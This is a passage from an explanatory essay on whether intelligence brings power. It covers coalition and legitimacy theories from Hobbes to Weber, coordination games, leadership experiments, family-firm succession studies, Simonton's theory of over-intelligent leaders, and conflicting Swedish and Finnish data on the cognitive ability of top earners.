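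Evidence from other countries suggests that control by party leaders can matter more. A study of Colombia by Hangartner, Ruiz and Tukiainen, cited by Jokela and colleagues, found that politicians were of higher quality when voters could choose individual candidates than when the party fixed the order of the list. This fits the idea that some party leaders put their own interests first. However, Swedish and Finnish politicians are about equally well selected, although only Finland leaves the choice of individuals to voters.

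Lost income is a poor explanation for the modest scores of chief executives. The head of a large company earns more than nearly all engineers and doctors, so an able manager who cares about money should want the job. If able people are reluctant to run companies, it must be because they dislike managing others or prefer their own profession.

The models are most likely to matter in places where researchers have no intelligence scores. Caselli and Morelli cite work on countries where pressure groups threaten politicians with violence, and no plausible salary would compensate an able person for a serious risk of death. The case for a trade-off between loyalty and competence is strongest in autocracies where a fallen ruler can expect no mercy. We can learn little about either situation from Sweden and Finland, since a Swedish mayor who appoints a brilliant deputy risks, at worst, losing office.

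## The view that power rests on coalitions, legitimacy and property

A mayor can overrule the municipality's lawyer without winning the argument. The lawyer may see every flaw in the mayor's plan and still carry it out, because the other employees, the banks and the courts treat the mayor's signature as binding. Selection on several traits, contests that reward confidence, and the incentives of candidates and selectors may explain how this person became mayor, but they don't explain why the lawyer obeys. Political theorists have worked on that question for centuries, and in their best-known answers, power comes from other people's cooperation, and the ruler's intelligence matters fairly little once that cooperation exists.

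### Combining against the strong

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest "by secret machination or by confederacy with others". Cleverness doesn't guarantee safety either. Someone who can outwit each of ten neighbours separately can still be overpowered if all ten act together.

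Hobbes also thought that people differ even less in mental ability than in strength. He believed that prudence is only experience, which everyone gains at the same rate, and that people's satisfaction with their own wisdom is a sign that they are about equally wise. The second argument is poor, since people may be satisfied only because they overrate themselves. Intelligence tests show large differences, so the control of more intelligent people by less intelligent ones still needs explaining. Hobbes's point that people can combine against a stronger person still holds, because it requires only that no individual is a match for everyone else together.

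*Hobbes on Power* reprints an earlier chapter that lists the things that give people power. The greatest human power combines the powers of many people who have agreed to let one person use them, as in a state. Having friends and servants is therefore a form of power. So is a reputation for power, because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to provide it. Hobbes compared power to a heavy object that moves faster the further it goes. On this account, someone who gets an early lead in followers, perhaps by luck, will tend to attract more.

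Hobbes included learning on his list but wrote that "The Sciences, are small Power", because few people have them and only those few can recognise them in others. A brilliant mathematician can't attract a following among people who don't understand the mathematics. Hobbes thought eloquence does give power, because it looks like prudence, and the experiments on talkative students support him. He made an exception for people with a reputation for good judgement in war and peace, because others are more willing to let them govern. So intelligence can bring power, but only if other people notice it and want to use it.

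In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed ethnographers' reports on small-scale societies without a state, including many foraging bands, and found something like Hobbes's confederacy of the weak. Band members often work together to restrain anyone who tries to dominate them, usually beginning with criticism and ridicule. If the person keeps giving orders, the others may ignore him or move away, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate their leaders. Bands may still have leaders, such as respected hunters, but they can only persuade.

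Boehm's survey is good evidence that ordinary people can hold back an exceptional one if they act together. The ethnographers didn't measure intelligence, so nobody knows how often the man a band held back was its cleverest member. The survey explains why the ablest forager doesn't rule the others, but not how a less able person comes to rule, which requires people to unite behind that person.

### Why the many obey the few

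The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that nothing in human affairs is more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. The governed always have more force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Hume thought this applied even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to persuade the mamluks, the soldiers who controlled those subjects for him. Modern weapons have reduced the number of people whose opinions a dictator needs to worry about, but he still can't operate an army alone.

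Hume thought that government rests on three opinions: that it is useful, that the rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. Fear can add to a ruler's authority but cannot create it. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people, so any further power must come from what people think of him or what they presume others think. Everyone could therefore privately despise a ruler and still obey, because each expects the rest to obey. Hume treated wisdom the same way. People's affection for a wise sovereign has great influence, but only if the sovereign already holds a public position; otherwise, that wisdom would affect only a small circle.

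Economists call this a coordination problem, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do. An invented example shows how it can keep people obedient. A superior gives ten subordinates an order they all dislike, and each must decide whether to obey without seeing what the others do. Those who obey get 0. If fewer than six refuse, each refuser loses 10, perhaps by being fired. If six or more refuse, the superior backs down and each refuser gains 2.

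If they all expect the others to obey, each compares 0 with −10 and obeys. If they all expect the others to refuse, each compares 2 with 0 and refuses. General obedience and general refusal are both stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to act differently. All ten prefer general refusal, but that doesn't bring it about. Somebody who thinks that the refusal will succeed with probability *p* should join it only if

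2*p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 0, which means *p* ≥ 5/6

The refusal succeeds only if at least five of the other nine also refuse. If they decide independently, each needs to be about 65% likely to refuse. A group can therefore keep obeying even when everyone thinks each of the others is slightly more likely to refuse than to obey.

Suppose one of the ten is far more intelligent than the superior and the other nine. She can see that all ten would be better off refusing, but the others probably can too. She would still lose 10 by refusing alone, so she obeys. If she announces her refusal before the others decide, and they believe her, the 65% falls only to about 60%. She can change the outcome only by changing what the others expect of each other. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, use the term "social credibility" for how well a leader can persuade people that the circumstances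 are good and that the rest of the group will go along. Replacing the superior with someone more or less intelligent would not change anyone's choice.

The result depends on the ten being unable to see each other's decisions. If they spoke in turn, and each trusted the rest to act in their own interest, the first would refuse and the others would follow. This may be one reason insecure rulers ban public meetings.

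The example also suggests why some rulers fall suddenly. Nicolae Ceaușescu had led Romania for 24 years when a crowd in Bucharest began to boo him during a speech on 21 December 1989. He fled by helicopter the next day. His intelligence had not changed, but Romanians had learned that many others were willing to defy him.

### Whom people think they should obey

People can use legitimacy to judge which of the stable outcomes to expect. If everyone believes that a particular person has the right to give orders, each can predict that the others will comply. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) described three grounds for this belief. Traditional authority rests on long-established custom, as with a hereditary prince. Charismatic authority rests on personal devotion to a leader, such as a prophet or war hero. Legal authority rests on rules, and people obey whoever holds office under those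 rules.

Only charisma depends directly on the leader's personal qualities, and a leader can have it through courage or apparent revelation without being especially intelligent. A prince gets his position by birth. Legal rules can require ability, for example through an examination for a post, but people then obey whoever holds the post, even if someone else would now score higher.

Titles also have a practical advantage over ability because everyone can see who has them. If the ten subordinates tried to obey the most intelligent person in the room, they would first have to agree on who that was. This could take a long time because, as Hobbes observed, almost everyone thinks they are wiser than most other people. A rule such as "the eldest child inherits" leaves much less to argue about, even though it is a very poor way to find talent.

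Weber thought that rulers also need a staff and material resources. The staff stay loyal partly because they would otherwise lose their pay and honour. In the example, if a superior pays five of the ten slightly more than 2 units each for obeying, those five are better off obeying, whatever the others do. The remaining five can then never reach the six they need. The superior can therefore control all ten for a little over 10 units in total, even if some of them are much cleverer than the superior.

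The resources matter because experts can do little without them. A medieval vassal supplied his own horses and equipment, so his lord had to share power with him. Weber pointed out that no official in a modern state owns the money he pays out or the weapons he controls, and compared officials to factory workers, who don't own the machines they use. A general who is more intelligent than the defence minister cannot simply take the tanks. The general could order the troops to turn against the government, but would need them to expect each other to obey.

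Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive who wrote about management, argued in 1938 that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. According to *Authority Revisited*, Barnard thought subordinates accept an order if they understand it, can carry it out, and think it serves the organisation and is compatible with their own interests. An intelligent subordinate may be better at noticing when an order fails these conditions. But Barnard believed that people are indifferent to most orders they get at work and comply without weighing them up. *Barnard's Regret* recounts that nearly two decades later, he came to think moral responsibility might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority does.

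Barnard's account makes control look more voluntary than it often is. His conditions concern one person deciding whether to accept one order, but the risk of refusing depends on what everyone else does. An employee who refuses alone may lose the job, but if the whole department refuses, the boss may withdraw the order. "Acceptance" therefore covers both people who think the boss has a right to decide and people who would rebel if they expected others to join them.

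### Elected and randomly chosen leaders

Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014), in *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, tested whether giving somebody the position of leader is enough to change what a group does. They put 295 students into 59 groups of five "employees". In each round, everybody chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40 in steps of ten. Their pay in the game's currency was

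200 − 5 × (own hours) + 6 × (lowest hours in the group)

Each of the five would earn 240 if they all chose 40, and 200 if they all chose 0. But someone who moved from 0 to 10 would pay 50 for certain and get back 60 only if the other four moved too. Moving is worthwhile only if the chance that all four will move is at least 5/6, the same threshold as for the ten subordinates. By the end of the first six rounds, the lowest choice was 0 in 55 of the 59 groups.

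Some groups then got a leader, who could only send the others a typed message before each round. Brandts and colleagues chose some leaders at random and let other groups elect theirs. In half the conditions they also raised the bonus for the group's lowest hours from 6 to 10. The table shows the average of the groups' lowest hours in the last six rounds.

| Leader | Bonus unchanged | Bonus raised |
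|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 |
| Chosen at random | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Elected | 25.5 | 38.7 |

Having a leader made a large difference even if the leader got the job by chance. Most leaders told everyone to choose 40. Any of the five could have worked that out, but only the leader could tell all the others at the same time. This supports the idea that a position can give somebody influence regardless of who they are.

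The voters saw how many of five trivia questions each candidate had answered correctly and how much effort each had made in the first six rounds. They favoured candidates who had done well on both. But leaders' trivia scores made no apparent difference to their groups' performance. Groups whose leaders had scored above the median for leaders averaged 28.3, and the rest 28.4. Five trivia questions are a very crude test of intelligence, and the game required little intelligence, so this shows only that the voters gave weight to a score that was a poor guide to group performance.

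The elected leaders did somewhat better than the random ones, although the evidence for a difference is fairly weak because there were only 20 of each. The elected leaders did better because they sent more messages relevant to the game, especially in the early rounds. Perhaps being elected made them feel more responsible. Brandts and colleagues found that the same message had about the same effect whoever sent it, which suggests that people were not much more willing to follow a leader they had chosen.

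So the experiment supports the coordination theory well, but gives hardly any support to the idea that legitimacy makes followers more obedient. An earlier experiment by Levy and colleagues, which Brandts and colleagues summarise, gave legitimacy slightly more support. Groups gave more to a common fund under elected leaders and followed their suggestions a little more closely. However, the voters had read a short statement from each candidate, so they may have been following the best plan.

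The game also leaves out the hardest part of ruling, which is getting people to obey unwelcome orders. To do that, a superior needs people to expect one another to obey even when they would prefer that everyone refuse. In the game, all five players wanted the same result, so a leader who said "choose 40" was asking for something that would benefit everyone. Leaders sometimes fail even at this easier task. In an earlier study by Brandts and Cooper, 9 of 27 groups whose leaders could send messages still failed completely in the last five rounds.

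### How owners control abler people

Property gives people control over others because an owner can hire them. Suppose somebody of average intelligence inherits a company that would make €1 million a year under her own management. An excellent manager could raise this to €1.3 million. He earns €150,000 elsewhere, so she offers him €200,000. He is €50,000 better off, and she keeps €1.1 million and no longer has to go to work. Even if he is much more intelligent than she is, she can dismiss him because she owns the company.

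The manager can't take the factory with him if he leaves, because the courts, the customers and the other employees all recognise it as the owner's. Hume called this shared belief an opinion of the right to property, and it works the same way as obedience to a ruler. An employee who decides that inherited wealth is unjust will gain no control over the factory unless many other people start to act on the same belief.

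An owner's control over a manager depends on the manager's alternatives. *Power and Leadership* (Bar-Yam, 2018) describes economic power as people handing over decisions about their own actions for payment. If the only alternative to a job is starvation, taking the job is much like obeying a threat, but a manager with three other offers can insist on doing things his own way. Intelligence often brings better offers, so it protects people from owners' control more reliably than it puts them in charge of owners.

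Owners can also give the top job to a relative, and Swedish heirs scored lower on average than hired chief executives. In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) used 5,334 changes of chief executive in Denmark between 1994 and 2002 to study what happens to companies when control passes to a relative.

Bennedsen and colleagues compared companies by the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is mostly a matter of chance. Comparing family successors directly with outsiders would be misleading, because families may be more likely to appoint an outsider when the company has better prospects. A relative took over in 39% of cases if the first child was a boy, compared with 29.4% if it was a girl. The two groups of companies were similar in profitability, age and size at the time of the change, so if those with first-born sons then did worse, the extra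 family appointments were the likely cause.

Bennedsen and colleagues estimated that appointing a relative of the old chief executive instead of an outsider reduced annual operating profit by at least 4% of the company's assets, or at least €400,000 a year for a company with €10 million in assets. The loss was especially large in fast-growing industries and in those with highly skilled workers. The outsiders were more likely than the relatives to have been to college and to have run a company before. They also outperformed the relatives when the old chief executive's family stayed on the board, so the results probably reflect the managers themselves and not a change in who supervised them.

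These families gave up a lot of money to keep a relative in charge. An owner can do this for years, while a mayor who wasted money on the same scale would have to face the voters. But owners also take a risk, because among less profitable companies, those run by relatives were more likely to go bankrupt or close than comparable companies run by outsiders.

The estimate is less secure than it looks, because the two groups differed by only about ten percentage points in how often a relative took over. If each family appointment has an effect of four points, companies with first-born sons and those with first-born daughters would differ by only about 0.4 points on average. The method also assumes that a first child's sex affects the company only through the choice of successor. *Planning for Family Succession*, a more recent study, casts some doubt on this. It describes succession as a long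 process that begins when the first child is born, and sons and daughters already differ in income, shareholdings and board seats well before the parent leaves. A father who expects his son to take over might run the company differently for decades.

The newer study also found that the departing chief executive's own children did not appear to do worse than professional chief executives, though other relatives did. Perhaps the children had learned the business at home. If this is right, inheriting a company from a parent is less damaging than the Danish results suggest. The two studies can show that ownership lets less qualified people run companies, but not how intelligent those people were, because neither study measured intelligence.

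### The reply that intelligence builds power

People have to build coalitions, win offices and acquire property before they can rely on them, and intelligence may help with all three. Politicians in Sweden and Finland score above average on intelligence tests, and intelligent people tend to earn more. An intelligent ruler may also be better at noticing which followers are wavering. On this view, positions and alliances are tools that intelligent people use to get their way.

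*Leaders in Social Movements* (Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from trade unions in Myanmar's garment factories. Union leaders there earn no extra money and many suffer for the role, so they have to gain followers without pay or threats. The elected presidents scored about 6.3 on a short test of visual reasoning, and ordinary workers scored 4.5. This supports the reply, though there were only 18 presidents.

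Below the presidents are line leaders, who recruit members and organise them on the factory floor. They scored no higher than ordinary workers on the test, but they were more outgoing, conscientious and persistent. Boudreau and colleagues secretly placed some of them in discussion groups about the minimum wage. Workers in those groups ended up 22% closer to the union's preferred wage. Line leaders from other factories, whom the workers were unlikely to know, seemed to have a similar effect. Line leaders rarely mentioned their union role, and the more charismatic ones were better at building agreement. So their influence came largely from their personal qualities, which is consistent with the reply, but those qualities did not include a high test score.

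A second experiment tested the coordination theory outside the laboratory. Boudreau and colleagues invited workers to give up the rest of their only free day for a survey that would help the union, and promised a donation to the union's training centre for every discussion group whose members all came. Some workers learned that a line leader would invite just one person in their group, and others that the leader would invite everyone but one. Attendance was 36% higher when the leader was to invite everyone but one. A personal invitation from a leader had no effect by itself, so workers apparently came because they expected the others to come. The pandemic cut the study short, so the result is uncertain, but it fits the theory that leaders get their power by changing people's expectations of each other.

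The reply and the coalition theory are both consistent with intelligent people being somewhat more likely to reach powerful positions. They differ on how much intelligence matters after that, and studies of people who gain or lose a position by chance could help to decide between them. A mayor who loses an election by twenty votes, for example, is still as intelligent as she was in office. If officials stop returning her calls, her power came from the office. If five years later she still gets her way on many local questions, more often than equally experienced people with lower test scores, her intelligence accounted for more of her power.

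Heirs could provide another test, because they get control through birth. Researchers could link Swedish heirs' intelligence scores from conscription tests to the later history of their companies. Less intelligent heirs should keep control about as long as more intelligent ones with similar companies if power rests mainly on property, but should gradually lose it to cleverer managers, partners or relatives if power rests mainly on intelligence. The researchers would have to separate heirs who lost control from those who chose to sell, since more intelligent heirs may prefer to do other work.

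## Whether intelligence stops helping near the top

Intelligence might help people gain power only up to a point. Very intelligent leaders might lose their followers, who find them hard to understand. Or, among the best-paid people, the top earners might be no more intelligent than the rest. Either could be true without the other, since a brilliant manager might be unpopular with the staff and still earn a fortune.

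In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the broader claim that extra IQ points bring no measurable advantage above about 120. That would mean intelligence stops helping, whereas the claim about followers is that more of it does harm.

### Leaders who are too intelligent for their followers

Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied exceptionally gifted children in the 1920s and 1930s, noticed that children usually follow somebody more intelligent than themselves. But if the gap was larger than about 30 IQ points, she wrote, they would not accept the leader or would soon stop following. She knew of exceptions, including an eleven-year-old boy with an IQ near 180 who ran for president of a high-school class whose members were about sixteen. When a rival's supporter objected to a president in knee pants, the boy pointed to a portrait of George Washington and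 reminded the class that Washington had worn them too. He won by a large majority.

Hollingworth relied on her own observations of children, which may not apply to adults. An eight-year-old with an IQ of 130 reasons like a child of more than ten, and may want to play different games from other eight-year-olds. Hollingworth thought many of the difficulties of gifted children fade as they grow up, partly because older students are in classes with people more like themselves.

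In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned the idea into a mathematical theory. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains and tests it. The theory first assumes that people defer to somebody who is better than they are at solving the group's problems. If nothing else mattered, a leader's influence would depend on the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader. That share is 50% for a leader of average intelligence, 84% for one who is one SD above average, and 98% for one who is two SDs above. More intelligence would therefore always add influence, though each further SD above average would add less.

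Simonton then added two complications. People can follow the reasoning of somebody up to about one SD more intelligent than they are, and beyond that they no longer understand the leader's proposals. People who are more intelligent than the leader are potential rivals, because they can see the flaws in a plan and suggest a better one. If the leader is *z* SDs above the group's average, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below that point, the leader's influence is

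[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

The first bracket is the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but can still follow, and the second is the share who are rivals. Influence is greatest at *z* = ½ + ln 2 ≈ 1.19, which is an IQ of about 118 in a group that averages 100. The table shows how influence changes with the leader's IQ.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent members who can follow | Rivals | Influence |
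|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16% |
| 107.5 | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 145 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

If rivals didn't matter, the best IQ for a leader would be about 107.5, the level the most people can follow. Simonton thought this was more realistic for groups that mainly want a leader to look after their relationships and morale.

Under this theory, a group has a reason to pass over its most intelligent member even if nobody mistakes confidence for ability. About 12% of the group score higher than the ideal leader, so there is a 71% chance that ten members chosen at random include at least one such person. But the theory cannot explain why politicians aren't more intelligent than they are. A politician's group is roughly the whole population, and Swedish members of parliament, with an average IQ of about 113, are below the predicted peak,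 so voters who behaved as Simonton assumed would prefer somebody slightly brighter.

The IQ at which influence peaks hardly depends on how large a gap followers can tolerate. If they can follow somebody up to *d* SDs above them, the peak is *d*/2 + ln 2/*d* SDs above the mean. Hollingworth's limit of 30 points, or two SDs, puts it at an IQ of 120, and any limit between half an SD and three SDs puts it between 118 and 126. So we can't infer much from a peak near 120 about the size of the gap that followers will accept. The limit matters more for people far beyond the peak. A leader with an IQ of 145 has about a tenth of the ideal leader's influence under Simonton's limit, but more than a quarter under Hollingworth's.

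The benefit of more intelligence also depends on whether leaders can make themselves understood. In the theory, intelligent leaders don't simplify what they say, because doing so might seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and naive to the others. If leaders can simplify without giving either impression, their listeners' understanding no longer limits them, and more intelligence always helps. The eleven-year-old who invoked George Washington evidently could do this. Plenty of intelligent people explain things badly, but many adults explain difficult things for a living, so the theory's assumption is probably too strong.

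Simonton also allowed for groups that differ in average intelligence. The ideal leader's IQ is always about 18 points above the group's average, so it is about 118 for a group that averages 100 and about 128 for one that averages 110. Someone too intelligent to lead a sales team might do well in charge of a physics laboratory.

### The test on middle managers

Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. For logistical reasons, only 171 took an intelligence test, the 12-minute Wonderlic, and their average IQ was about 111. For each manager, an average of nearly eight subordinates, colleagues and superiors filled in an anonymous questionnaire. It covered the manager's desirable behaviour, such as inspiring people, setting a strategy and helping staff reach their goals, and undesirable behaviour, such as avoiding decisions.

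The office staff in these companies probably had an average IQ of about 106, so Antonakis and colleagues predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of about 124. Ratings in fact rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. This curve was statistically significant for eight of the ten desirable kinds of behaviour, and ratings of the managers' overall effectiveness followed a similar curve. Intelligence had no clear relationship with undesirable behaviour, so people didn't see the cleverest managers as neglectful.

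Antonakis and colleagues suggest that they may have overestimated the staff's average IQ by four points, or that these managers' jobs were slightly more about people than about tasks. Office staff's IQ scores may also vary less than the general population's. If the spread were four-fifths as wide, and people could follow a manager up to 15 points above them, the formula would put the peak at almost exactly 120. A theory with this many adjustable parts can fit a range of results, so the near match is less impressive.

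The evidence that ratings rise up to an IQ of around 120 is much better than the evidence that they fall afterwards. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, about 38 of the 171 were above the peak and only about ten had an IQ above 130. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a parabola to the data, and a parabola has to fall after its peak at the same rate as it rose. Theirs implies that a manager with an IQ of 135 gets the same ratings as one with an IQ of 105, but a parabola could show a decline even if ratings levelled off at 120. To check that the curve wasn't merely fitting noise, they predicted each manager's ratings from the data on all the others, and the predictions were about 10% more accurate when they included intelligence. But this check compared the curve only with no effect at all, so it can't show whether ratings fall or level off.

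Selection could also exaggerate the decline. Like the short basketball prospects described earlier, managers with modest scores may have needed other strengths to get that far. The cleverest managers would then have lower ratings because they were worse with people, rather than because they were too clever for others to understand. Antonakis and colleagues adjusted for personality, which should remove some of this problem, but is unlikely to remove all of it because the managers assessed their own personalities.

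They also didn't measure the raters' intelligence. The University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, says the study showed that a leader's ideal IQ depends directly on the team's average. The theory predicts this, but the researchers only assumed an average for the staff. Testing it would require comparing managers of equal intelligence who lead groups of different intelligence. The British Psychological Society is more careful, and notes that the results don't necessarily give an optimal IQ for all leaders.

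Antonakis and colleagues limit the finding to how people see their leaders. They think a manager can be too intelligent to get good ratings and still get good results, and they expect any peak to be much higher for chief executives, whose work is more strategic.

### Evidence that more intelligence keeps helping

*How Smart Should the President Be?*, an article in Scientific American by the psychologist David Hambrick, describes several studies that looked for a point at which intelligence stops being useful. A team led by Paul Sackett examined academic and job performance in four data sets, each with thousands of people. In all four, performance rose linearly with cognitive ability. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed children who were already far above average, and those with the highest scores tended to achieve the most as adults, which suggests that intelligence beyond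 an IQ of 120 still helps with some kinds of achievement.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) used four long-running studies of about 48,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who scored higher on cognitive tests in youth generally did better in education and work, and the paper found no sign of a level above which a higher score did harm.

This is good evidence against Gladwell's claim, but it doesn't refute Simonton's. An engineer can do excellent work without anyone having to follow her. Sackett's students and workers needed to perform well, while the managers in the 2017 study needed other people to approve of how they led. Simonton's work on American presidents suggests that leaders who perform better don't always win more support. By his estimates, which he had to infer from biographical facts, more intelligent presidents received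 higher ratings from experts but won election by narrower margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb put the idea more cynically in 1969, writing that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

The Swedish scores rule out the idea that very intelligent people are generally unable to lead. Of the men who ran large companies, 17% had the top score on the conscription test, which only about 4% of all men get. So a man in that group, with an IQ above 126, was about four times as likely as the average man to reach such a post. Very high intelligence could still do some harm to a career, since he might have been even more likely to get there if his colleagues had found him easier to understand. The result is also consistent with Simonton's theory, because future chief executives mostly work with other managers, who are themselves above average in intelligence.

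### The plateau among Swedish earners

The claim about top earners rests mainly on one Swedish study, which Cowen reported. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked about 59,000 men's cognitive test scores from conscription to their later wages. Scores stopped rising with pay above about €60,000 a year, at about one standard deviation above the mean, and dipped slightly for the top 1%.

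The researchers also ranked occupations by prestige and found a similar but weaker plateau. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament had no relationship with cognitive ability. These professions do differ in their scores, and Swedish doctors clearly outscore members of parliament, but near the top, more prestigious occupations don't tend to have higher scores.

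Keuschnigg and colleagues explain the plateau by family background and luck. A rich or well-connected family can get someone into a highly paid career. An early lucky break can also lead to others, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. A young lawyer who happens to join a famous case may get better clients because of it, and those clients attract more, while an equally able colleague never gets that first break.

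An invented example shows how this could produce a plateau. Suppose that 1,000 people out of 10,000 are very able, and that 1,500 people earn a good salary, of whom 600, or 40%, are very able. If a tenth of the 1,500 then become rich by pure luck, about 60 of those 150 will be very able, again 40%. Ability helped people earn a good salary but not go from there to the top, so the share of very able people stays level. Now suppose that another 50 people get equally high pay through their families, whatever their ability, and that only five of them are very able. The share at the top falls to 65 out of 200, or about 33%, so the richest group is less able on average than the one below.

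Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a more general model that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. Simulated people go through a series of trials, and their chance of success in each depends on their skill and how often they have already succeeded. When past success has a large effect, the people with the most successes are less skilled, on average, than people with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled people gain little from luck because they would mostly succeed anyway. They are also rare, so lucky people of moderate skill outnumber them at the top.

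A plateau appears only if luck, or something else unrelated to intelligence, matters more at the top than lower down. Luck that follows a bell curve and simply adds to skill doesn't produce one.

Something other than luck or family may set the highest earners apart. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where Bol works, says the research covered only cognitive skills and asks whether top wages are related to other forms of ability. Chief executives stand out more in non-cognitive ability than in intelligence, and the same could be true of other top earners. The plateau is evidence that intelligence doesn't separate the highest earners from other high earners in this sample, but it is much weaker evidence that no other trait does. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers going further, writing that extreme success is more likely due to family resources or luck than to ability.

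### The opposite result in Finland and Norway

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no plateau in the link between intelligence and earnings in Finland or Norway. They used data on more than 350,000 men in each country, according to Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and the link was steepest near the top. Almost none of the top earners had very low scores.

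*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft on the Finnish data, compares them closely with the Swedish data. The table also uses the description of the Swedish sample quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023).

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Men studied | 59,387 | about 336,000 in the strictest sample |
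| Who they were | Swedish-born, joined the labour force in 1991–2003 | Finnish-born, born in 1962–74 |
| Age when earning | 11 years centred on 40 | 35–45 |
| Test | before military service | first weeks of military service |
| Share of men tested | about 94% | about 80% |
| Earnings | wages | wages and income from a business |

Several of these differences matter little. The Finnish curve kept its shape when Terviö left out business income, measured earnings only up to age 40, or replaced the nine-point score with a finer one. He also found that more intelligent men earned more at every level, and that higher earners were more intelligent. So the disagreement isn't just due to one study measuring how intelligent high earners are and the other measuring how much intelligent people earn.

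The Finnish wage data are top-coded, meaning that the statistics office replaced every wage in the top 1% with the median for that 1%. This affected almost 90% of the yearly wages of the men in the top 1% of earners. Terviö points out that top-coding could make the relationship look flatter near the top, so it can't explain why the Finnish curve is steep. But the data can't show much about differences within the top 1%, so a plateau could still exist among the top 0.1% of earners.

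Chance isn't a good explanation either. The top 1% of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men, but that is enough to estimate their average to within about one IQ point. If the top 1% scored only a point lower than the next 1%, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The selection of the Swedish sample seems more suspicious. The study needed a conscription score and 11 years of earnings around the age of 40, so it kept fewer than one in ten of the 670,203 men who joined the labour force between 1991 and 2003. Some of them had taken the test between 1971 and 1977, so they were already in their thirties in 1991. If "joined" means that they had not worked full time before, they were unusual, perhaps with very long studies or interrupted careers. It isn't obvious why this would flatten the curve only among high earners, but the Finnish sample is safer to generalise from because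 it includes most men of a generation.

Terviö suggests two other possibilities. The two countries may draw the line between earnings and capital income differently, which would matter because company owners can often take their income as dividends or let the company grow in value. Future top earners in Sweden might also have taken the test less seriously than other men, though it is hard to see why this would happen in Sweden and not in Finland. He calls the difference a mystery and cannot think of an economic reason for it.

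*Replication package for Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg, and Marko Terviö* (Terviö and Bratsberg, 2024) contains the material needed to repeat the Finnish and Norwegian analysis. Running the same analysis on all Swedish men born in the same years would be the most direct way to find out whether the countries really differ.

### What a steep curve means

A graph of average intelligence against earnings percentile will bend upwards near the top even if intelligence counts equally at every level, because percentiles are further apart at the ends of a bell curve than in the middle. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of an SD, while moving from the 90th percentile to the average of the top 1% takes about 1.4 SDs. So although the Finnish figures are steepest at the top, they don't show that intelligence matters more for reaching the top 1% than for getting a good salary.

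The table compares Terviö's averages with what we would expect if earnings rank and intelligence had the same correlation, 0.43, throughout.

| Rank in earnings | Average percentile in intelligence, Finland | Expected with a constant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60 | 61 |
| 90th percentile | 68 | 66 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 80 |

The fit is close, so intelligence seems to keep helping at about the same rate in this part of the Finnish distribution. A constant correlation fits poorly in the lower half, where average scores hardly change with earnings until about the 40th percentile. So it is the Swedish plateau that needs a special explanation, because the Finnish result is roughly what happens when people succeed for several reasons at once.

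In the Finnish and Norwegian study, the average Finnish man in the top 1% of earners is at the 80th percentile in intelligence, and only 29% of the group have the top score on the nine-point scale. That score had also become easier to get, because Finnish results improved for years before the armed forces adjusted the scale. Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, connects the study with his claim that the top performers in almost any field are extremely smart, but the data don't support a claim that strong.

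The studies have more similar results for the top 1% of earners than their titles suggest. In all three countries, this group seems to score about one standard deviation above average, or an IQ of around 115. The results differ more for the rest of the top tenth. In Sweden, men in this group are about as intelligent as the top 1%, while in Finland they score noticeably lower.

This affects how often a less intelligent man outranks a more intelligent one within the elite. Suppose we pick one man from the top 1% of earners and another from around the 90th percentile. The richer man is less intelligent about half the time if the Swedish result is right, and still about a third of the time if the Finnish correlation is.

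### Pay is only loosely connected with power

Economists study earnings because tax records make them easy to measure, but a high salary doesn't necessarily give someone power over others. A specialist surgeon or a currency trader may earn more than a mayor who directs thousands of employees. If people with little power fill the top of the pay scale, a plateau there is weak evidence of who is in charge.

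Some industries also pay more than their workers' ability would suggest. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* found that talent in Swedish finance did not improve, either on average or at the top, as wages there rose extraordinarily. Finance professionals score lower than engineers on the conscription test. If more of the top earners work in finance, the average score at the top of the pay scale could fall, even if company boards and political parties choose people exactly as before.

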